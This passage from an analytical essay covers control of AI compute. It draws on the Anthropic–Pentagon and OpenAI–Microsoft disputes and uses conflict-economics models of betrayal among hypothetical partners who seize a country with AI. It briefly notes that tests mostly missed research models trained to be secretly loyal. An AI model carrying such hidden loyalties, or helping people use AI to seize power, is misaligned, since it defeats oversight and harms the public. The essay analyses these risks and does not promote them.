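According to Lawfare, the government's lawyers also argued that Anthropic might build undisclosed limits into its products to suit its own moral views. The judge pointed out that the Department and the cloud companies test every version before approving it, and that nothing in the record explained why this wasn't enough. But such tests can miss hidden behavior, as they mostly did with the models that researchers had trained to be secretly loyal. There is no evidence that Anthropic hid anything. A security chief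 who accepted a model from a partner would have more reason to worry than the Pentagon did.

The developer also decides whether there will be a next version. The appeals court in Washington emphasized this on 25 September, when it ruled for the Department by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority answered the point about the lack of a kill switch by saying that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." Each new Claude would carry whatever Anthropic had trained into it. The dissenting judge thought that the law covered only deliberate subversion, and that openly insisting on contract terms did not qualify.

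The government's conduct suggests that new versions matter. In April, while the ban was in force, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, and press reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The district judge took this as a sign that the government didn't really fear sabotage. The same conduct also shows that the government wanted more than an old copy that nobody could switch off.

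Anthropic could gain little from this because the Department had other suppliers, as Hegseth told the company in February. Switching was still slow. Several civilian agencies blocked Claude within days, but the military would need at least three months, according to an estimate relayed by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Military staff would have to rearrange the data they fed into the models, rework how they shared it with the intelligence agencies, and check that the replacements behaved as expected. Trump seems to have understood the problem, since he threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the transition.

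The legal result is still mixed. In August the California judge struck down one version of the label and found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The Washington court upheld another version under a broader law. On 13 October Anthropic asked that court for a rehearing, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Meanwhile, the Department could keep Claude out of its contracts.

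### The three disputes side by side

| Dispute | Possession | Control | Denial | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft, 2023 | Microsoft had the machines and a license to the models | The board had legal authority over OpenAI, but needed the staff to exercise it | The staff could leave. Microsoft could stop the machines, probably in breach of contract | The staff's threat to leave, backed by Microsoft's offer to hire them |
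| Anthropic and SpaceX, 2026 | SpaceX has the chips and buildings, Anthropic the weights | Anthropic decides what its rented chips do | SpaceX could stop the machines at once, or lawfully after notice. Anthropic could take its rent elsewhere after the same notice | No break so far. The companies agreed on longer minimum terms |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | The Department and its contractors had a working copy | The Department and its contractors | The Department could remove Claude. Anthropic could only withhold later versions | The government's power to exclude a supplier, with a rehearing request pending in November |

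The equal-copies view fits the Pentagon case best. Once the Department had a working copy on machines that Anthropic couldn't reach, it could use that copy as freely as Anthropic could use its own. The view fits the OpenAI case poorly, because Microsoft had the right to use the same models and was still anxious to hire OpenAI's staff.

The compute view explains why Anthropic couldn't stop the Pentagon from using Claude, but it also implies that companies that own the chips should get their way. Yet Microsoft learned of the most important decision at OpenAI too late to object, and SpaceX committed its chips for longer than Musk had wanted in May. But neither company ever cut off its customer, and both stood to lose contracts and revenue if they did. Their restraint is weak evidence of how an owner who has seized power and fears arrest would act.

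As Anthropic's position shows, if the company head in the three-partner case gives the security chief a working copy on the chief's own machines, the head will have no way to stop it. The head could keep that power by running the model only where the head's own engineers have the administrator accounts, but the chief would then have good reason to refuse. The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers when it fell out with Anthropic, but a security chief who fell out with the head would probably have only the old copy or a model that anyone can download.

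## Whether dependence on data centers makes betrayal more likely

Microsoft, SpaceX and the Pentagon all still had to deal with courts and customers after their disputes. Three people who have just overthrown a government mostly don't, so each has to consider how likely a surprise attack on the others is to work and what the attacker would lose. Economists and political scientists have simple models for both questions. The models can't predict what three particular people will do, but they show that dependence on data centers can make betrayal more or less likely. Betrayal is most tempting when one quick move captures the machines in working order, and less tempting when the machines are spread out or a fight would ruin them.

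### From shares of compute to chances of winning

A contest function turns each side's strength into a chance of winning. Economists most often use one that Gordon Tullock introduced for competitions over political favors. If one partner has *x* units of compute and the other has *y*, the first wins with probability

*p* = *x*ᵐ ÷ (*x*ᵐ + *y*ᵐ),

where *m* says how much a larger share counts.

| *m* | Chance for a partner with 80 units against 20 | Chance for a partner with 220 units against 1 |
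|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 94% |
| 1 | 80% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 94% | over 99.9% |

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that *m* can come close to zero but can't meaningfully equal it. As *m* approaches zero, according to Jia and Skaperdas (2011) in *Technologies of Conflict*, the outcome becomes a lottery unrelated to either side's strength. When *m* is very large, the stronger side always wins.

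The nuclear comparison is the case near *m* = 0, where extra warheads add nothing and the data-center owner's 220-to-1 lead would give no advantage over the security chief. At *m* = 0 each side has an even chance of winning everything. Some people would happily take that gamble, but hardly anyone would take it in a nuclear war, which would ruin the winner too. That ruin is why nuclear weapons deter, and it belongs in the losses from fighting, which the contest function doesn't include.

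Fu and Lu's work, which Jia and Skaperdas describe, offers one way to understand *m* = 1. Each unit of effort produces one independent attempt, and the side with the best single attempt wins. If 100 running copies each design an attack and 80 of them work for the owner, the best design comes from the owner's side 80 percent of the time. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, so the owner's real advantage is probably smaller, which would put *m* below 1. On a threshold task, *m* is close to 0 once both partners have enough copies. When two robot forces fight, *m* could be above 1, since Hirshleifer notes that an army gains enormously by going from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger.

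Hirshleifer proposed a second function, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' strength, not the ratio. He thinks it suits contests with hiding places, poor information and winners who get tired or distracted. A partner with no compute is certain to lose to a partner who has any under Tullock's function, but still has some chance under Hirshleifer's. In one of his examples, a side that puts up no resistance keeps about 7 percent of the prize. The second function is a better fit for a chief who has loyal officers and a city to hide in.

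Whether rivals can leave each other alone also depends on which function applies. Under Tullock's, if neither side has spent anything, the smallest effort raises a side's chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent, so at least one side always makes it. Under Hirshleifer's, the same effort raises the chance only slightly, and both sides may decide that it isn't worthwhile. Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) concludes that rivals with no government above them can keep coexisting only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and each of them has enough income to survive.

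Nobody has estimated *m* for a fight between AI systems, and Jia and Skaperdas found little work that estimates it even for ordinary wars. One study they review, by Rotte and Schmidt, found that in battles since 1600, surprise raised an attacker's chance of winning by about 14 percentage points and good leadership raised it by about 45. Historians rated surprise and leadership already knowing who had won, so the estimates may be too high.

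A contest function can account for surprise by multiplying the attacker's strength. If two partners have equal compute and *m* is 1, a multiplier of 1.22 gives whoever strikes first a 55 percent chance of winning, and a multiplier of 9 gives a 90 percent chance.

### When two partners can still agree

Even the winner of a fight loses something by fighting, so a good chance of winning isn't enough to make it worthwhile. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders go to war when they could agree on a division that reflects their chances and avoid those losses. Part of his answer is a condition for surprise attacks, which fits two partners well. For now, we leave out the company head and set the value of sole rule of the country at 1.

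1. The owner gets a share *s* of power, and the chief gets the remaining 1 − *s*.
2. An owner who strikes first wins everything with probability *p*₁ and pays a cost *c*₁, so striking is worth *p*₁ − *c*₁. The owner stays loyal only if *s* is at least that much.
3. The chief's chance when striking first is *p*₂ and the cost is *c*₂. The chief stays loyal only if 1 − *s* is at least *p*₂ − *c*₂.
4. The two shares add up to 1, so both can be satisfied only if *p*₁ + *p*₂ ≤ 1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂.

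If surprise made no difference, the two chances would add up to 1, and any loss from fighting would leave room for a deal. With surprise, they can add up to more than 1, because one is the owner's chance of winning a fight the owner starts and the other is the chief's chance of winning a fight the chief starts.

The numbers in these three cases are only illustrations.

| Case | Each partner's chance when striking first | Cost of fighting for each | Share each needs to stay loyal | Total needed | Can they agree? |
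|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spread over many sites | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.90 | Yes |
| One campus that an attacker can capture | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.60 | No |
| The same campus, if a fight would probably wreck it | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | Yes |

When the compute is spread across many sites, a surprise attack captures only some of it, and any division that gives each partner between 45 and 55 percent keeps both loyal. When control of a single campus decides the outcome, each partner needs 80 percent to stay loyal, so no division can keep both loyal. If a fight would probably wreck the campus, each partner again needs only 45 percent, and the same divisions work as with many sites.

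Even when a single campus decides everything, the partners would do better on average by sharing power than by fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, stresses that such deals always exist when fighting would leave less to share, but that it is hard to get anyone to keep them. Fearon, like Schelling, illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, each would most like to shoot the other in the back. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate because each can punish the other for cheating, but that threat doesn't deter a gunslinger who can kill his opponent first.

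Unequal compute doesn't by itself make a fight more likely. If the surprise multiplier is again 9, with *m* at 1 and costs of 0.1 each, the two first-strike chances add up to 1.8 under equal compute, which is too high for a deal. With an 80–20 split, the owner has a 97 percent chance and the chief 69 percent, and the total is still far too high. With the 220-to-1 split, the owner has almost 100 percent and the chief 4 percent, so a deal is possible again. But the chief would get at most about a tenth of the power, since an owner who is almost certain to win has little reason to offer more.

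Fearon doubts that leaders often attack purely to gain the advantage of striking first. The leaders of 1914 seem to have held extreme views about that advantage, yet they had lived at peace with the same military technology until that July. He thinks first-strike advantages more often make existing disputes harder to settle, by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep. The three partners are in a worse position than those leaders because the coup changed their situation overnight. A week before the coup, a partner who sent armed men into the data center would probably have gone to prison.

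### How long the damage lasts

The second and third cases differ only in the attacker's expected loss from the damage a fight does. That loss is 0.45 if the fight destroys half the prize on average, because the attacker had a 0.9 chance of winning it. For example, the fight might have a 60% chance of wrecking the campus, and a wrecked campus might leave the winner with a sixth of the power.

Stopping a data center is easier than capturing it, so a real one is probably closer to the third case than to the second. The exception is a site whose technicians will work for whoever occupies it. Occupying the building may then be enough to control the computing power, so the owner and the chief each have good reason to do it before the other does.

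Damage also deters a partner less if the winner can repair it, especially if that partner expects to rule for a long time. Suppose each year of rule is worth the same, and a fight is certain to put the campus out of use for two years, during which the winner survives but gains nothing. A partner who expects to rule for four years would lose half the prize, so a strike with a 90 percent chance of success is worth only 45 percent of it. A partner who expects to rule for thirty years would lose about 7 percent, so the same strike is worth 84 percent of the prize, close to the 90 percent it would be worth without any damage.

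Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe the same effect more generally. Fighting usually leaves the parties worse off this year than settling would, but winning can improve a party's position for many years, so people who care more about the future may be readier to fight now. Powell shows that this depends on the kind of damage the fight does. If it destroys a fixed share of every future year's benefits, that loss remains a strong reason to settle however patient the parties are.

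AI could make the partners plan further ahead. Forethought's researchers think coup leaders might stay in power indefinitely by using AI systems to pursue their goals far into the future. If so, losing two years would seem minor, unless the winner couldn't survive them. A regime that has replaced its police with AI might not last two weeks without its data center, so its leaders would have to treat the destruction of the campus as the loss of everything.

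The partners may also be more cautious than this calculation assumes. It treats half of a country as worth exactly half as much as all of it. If half is worth 0.85 to each of them, because they mainly want to be safe and rich, sharing is better than even an attack on a capturable campus, which is worth 0.8. Fearon similarly argues that weapons that raise the chances of both total victory and total defeat can make war less attractive to people who care most about survival. But people who join a plot to seize a country may not be especially cautious.

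### Promises about next year's chips

Two partners who agree today on how to divide power face what political scientists call a commitment problem. The partner who owns more compute can use it to run the regime's economy, design better chips and build more data centers. That partner can promise to keep sharing power, but will have less reason to keep the promise after growing stronger.

Suppose the owner and the chief have equal compute, surprise makes no difference, and *m* is 1. The owner is about to triple the size of the data center, which will raise the owner's chance of winning a fight from 50 to 75 percent. A fight would destroy 10 percent of everything.

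1. If the chief fights now, the chief can expect 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45 of the total.
2. After the expansion, the owner could get 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.675, by fighting, and so won't accept less.
3. That leaves the chief at most 0.325.
4. The chief therefore does better by fighting before the expansion.

In this example, the chief would prefer to wait only if a fight destroyed at least 20 percent of the prize. Powell shows that the same calculation applies to surprise attacks. A partner who keeps talking gives the other a chance to strike first, which shifts the balance of power as a new data center does.

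The owner could try to compensate the chief for waiting. If both expect the regime to last thirty years and the owner's advantage grows gradually, the owner would have to give the chief everything for about five and a half years to make up for what the chief would lose afterwards. A large data center takes less than two years to build, so the owner wouldn't have that long. A sudden improvement in the model would leave even less time.

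All of this can apply even if the chief doesn't think badly of the owner. Fearon argues that a state losing power may attack because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. German and Austrian leaders in 1914 worried about what a stronger Russia could demand in the Balkans. Similarly, the chief might trust the owner never to send assassins but still expect to lose one ministry after another.

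*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's theory to states competing to build AI far more capable than people. It concludes that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before any state succeeds. The partners face the same problem on a smaller scale, though they live close enough to watch each other's movements.

The owner could avoid a fight by giving away some of the new strength. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, so that the rivals had less reason to attack. The partners could agree that whenever the owner installs 10,000 new chips, the chief also gets 10,000, at a site that the chief's people guard. But equal numbers of chips wouldn't help much if the chief had nobody who could run them.

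The size of each transfer also matters. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which two states never fight over territory if each small concession changes the balance only slightly, but may fight if one concession, such as a mountain pass, changes it a lot. In Powell's version, if a fight would destroy 10 percent of the prize, fighting is certain only when a single concession changes the chance of winning by at least 11 percentage points. Handing over a thousand chips at a time would stay well below that threshold, unlike handing over the administrator accounts for the regime's only campus. The partners would therefore find it easier to share compute that they can divide into small lots.

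Spreading the compute over many sites creates its own expense, because the partners have to guard the sites against each other. President Eisenhower had a similar worry in 1953. In a letter that Powell quotes, he told his secretary of state that deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might cost so much that it would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. With many sites, each partner gets 0.5 from an equal division and 0.45 from striking first. If each has to spend more than 0.05 on guards, spare servers and spies for as long as the partnership lasts, striking first becomes the better choice because it ends the expense.

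### What a third partner changes

The company head's presence may make the partnership more stable. In *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model a group whose members each have a fixed amount of power and can't make binding promises. Members who together hold more than half of the group's power can expel the rest, who then lose everything. The survivors face the same choice.

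Suppose the owner has 45 percent of the power, the head 35 and the chief 20. Any two of them could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then have more than half of the remaining power and could expel the other. If the owner and the head removed the chief, the owner would remove the head next. The head can foresee this and refuses to take part. The chief refuses to ally with either of the others for the same reason, so all three stay.

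With the 220-to-1 split this protection disappears. The owner already has more than half and can expel the other two without help.

The model only partly applies to partners who depend on AI. It assumes that power adds up like votes, but in the three-partner case each partner has a different part of what a data center needs. Two partners might have 80 percent of the power on paper and still be unable to run a site whose engineers work for the third. It also assumes that the larger side always wins, so the chief in the model couldn't gain anything by moving at night. Most importantly, the model's stability depends on a betrayer needing an accomplice who is afraid of being next, and a partner whose AI can do the accomplice's work doesn't need to persuade anyone.

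Svolik's *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009) studies a dictator who shares power with a ruling coalition. The dictator can use the position to gain power at the coalition's expense, and the coalition tries to prevent this by threatening a coup. Svolik distinguishes contested dictatorships, where this threat still limits the leader, from established ones, where the leader has become too strong for the threat to work. Owning the data center could turn a contested leader into an established one. The other two partners would have to act while they could still stop the machines, and the leader would have a strong incentive to make each new building look harmless.

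Ordinary dictators also commonly try to survive by hiring loyal people for jobs that need competent ones, according to *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on such regimes. With a model that was both loyal and competent, a leader would not have to choose between the two. The leader could then dismiss the partners sooner, because the regime would no longer need their skills.

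In some groups, one partner may hold every layer of control over the data center from the start. That owner has little to fear from a surprise attack. If the owner's chance of winning is 0.99 and a partner's is 0.02, the two add up to 1.01, and Fearon's condition holds easily. The other partners would never have been the owner's equals and would have nothing to fight with, so the owner could dismiss them one at a time without a battle, as a chief executive dismisses vice-presidents.

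### Chips that the other partners can't see

All these calculations assume that the partners know one another's chances. Fearon describes how war can follow when the two sides don't, as with Japan and Russia in 1904. Russia's leaders thought Japan would not dare to attack and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan had better spies and knew how good its own army had become. It couldn't just tell the Russians, because they would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win could have spoiled the plan.

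Partners with hidden servers are in Japan's position. Say the compute is spread over many sites and each partner's true chance of winning by striking first is 0.55. If both believe it is 0.65, each demands 0.55 of the power, and the demands add up to 1.1. They fail to agree, though they would have agreed if they had known the true odds.

The owner can hardly hide a large new data center, but the chief can hide a thousand scattered chips. Either of them can hide a better way of running the chips they have. The chief might build up a secret reserve purely for protection, but it protects the chief only if the owner knows it exists, and an owner who knows where it is can destroy it.

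Inspections could help, but inspectors would also learn where the cables run. The partners could limit this by having engineers from all three staffs count chips and measure electricity use without learning the layout of the rooms. These checks might reveal a secret expansion at a known site, but they wouldn't reveal an undeclared one.

A partner's suspicions can also cause trouble when they are wrong. An owner who orders extra cooling equipment for a hot summer may look like someone preparing to install more chips. If the other two partners think they have only a few weeks before those chips start running, they may act without waiting for an explanation.

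### Enemies outside the group

An outside enemy gives the partners a reason to stay together, because a fight would weaken the winner. If an attacker can capture the campus intact, striking first is worth 0.8. But if the fight adds a one-in-three chance that rebels or a foreign army will then overthrow the winner, striking first is worth only 0.9 × ⅔ − 0.1, or 0.5, which is no better than sharing equally. A new regime with many enemies could therefore hold together even though its data center would be easy to seize.

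The effect weakens as the regime becomes safer. Once the partners have disarmed the opposition and reached an understanding with neighboring states, a partner who betrays the others has less to fear from outsiders. Betrayal may therefore be more likely after the coup has clearly succeeded than in its first weeks.

An outside enemy can also offer one partner a way out. A foreign government that can't defeat all three partners might promise the company head safety and a laboratory in return for the administrator passwords. The government could easily keep that promise, so the head might trust it more than anything the owner says.

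A partner may want a foreign war. Powell describes a ruling faction that may choose war with another state over a settlement, even though the settlement would leave the country as a whole better off, if winning would make the faction more likely to keep power at home. The security chief could gain in this way if war brought more robots, servers and emergency powers. The owner and the head might see the danger and settle with the foreign enemy first, or remove the chief while they still could.

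### Whether infighting protects everyone else

People outside the group might hope that the partners will destroy one another. Conflict inside the group could help outsiders by discouraging people from starting a coup, stopping the regime's machines for a time, or making a partner look for allies among the opposition.

The first effect may be weak. In the case of the easily captured campus, the attacker can expect 0.8 and the victim nothing. If each of two partners is equally likely to strike first, joining the coup is worth 0.4 on average, compared with 0.5 if the partnership lasts. The prospect of betrayal therefore removes only a fifth of the value. The risk would discourage someone who already has a comfortable life, and more so if losing means death, but an ambitious person might expect to strike first.

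The second effect depends on how badly the fight damages the data center. A fight that shuts it down for a month gives the opposition a month in which the regime can't read everybody's mail or direct its robots. But the partners have the most reason to avoid that kind of fight. They are most likely to betray one another when the winner can take the machines in working order, and the disruption might then last only one night.

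Afterwards the country may have one ruler instead of three, and Forethought's researchers warn that concentrating power this far could lead to atrocities. While there are several partners, one of them can refuse an order to start a massacre, or warn the intended victims. A sole ruler with an obedient model and an undamaged data center wouldn't need anyone else's agreement to order one.

The third effect could matter more, because a partner who expects to lose has something to offer outsiders. The company head could give the opposition the weights, and the chief could leave a gate unguarded. Either would need a reason to trust the new allies to keep their promises after winning, and the partners had the same problem with each other. A court that could enforce an amnesty would help, but the coup may have closed it.
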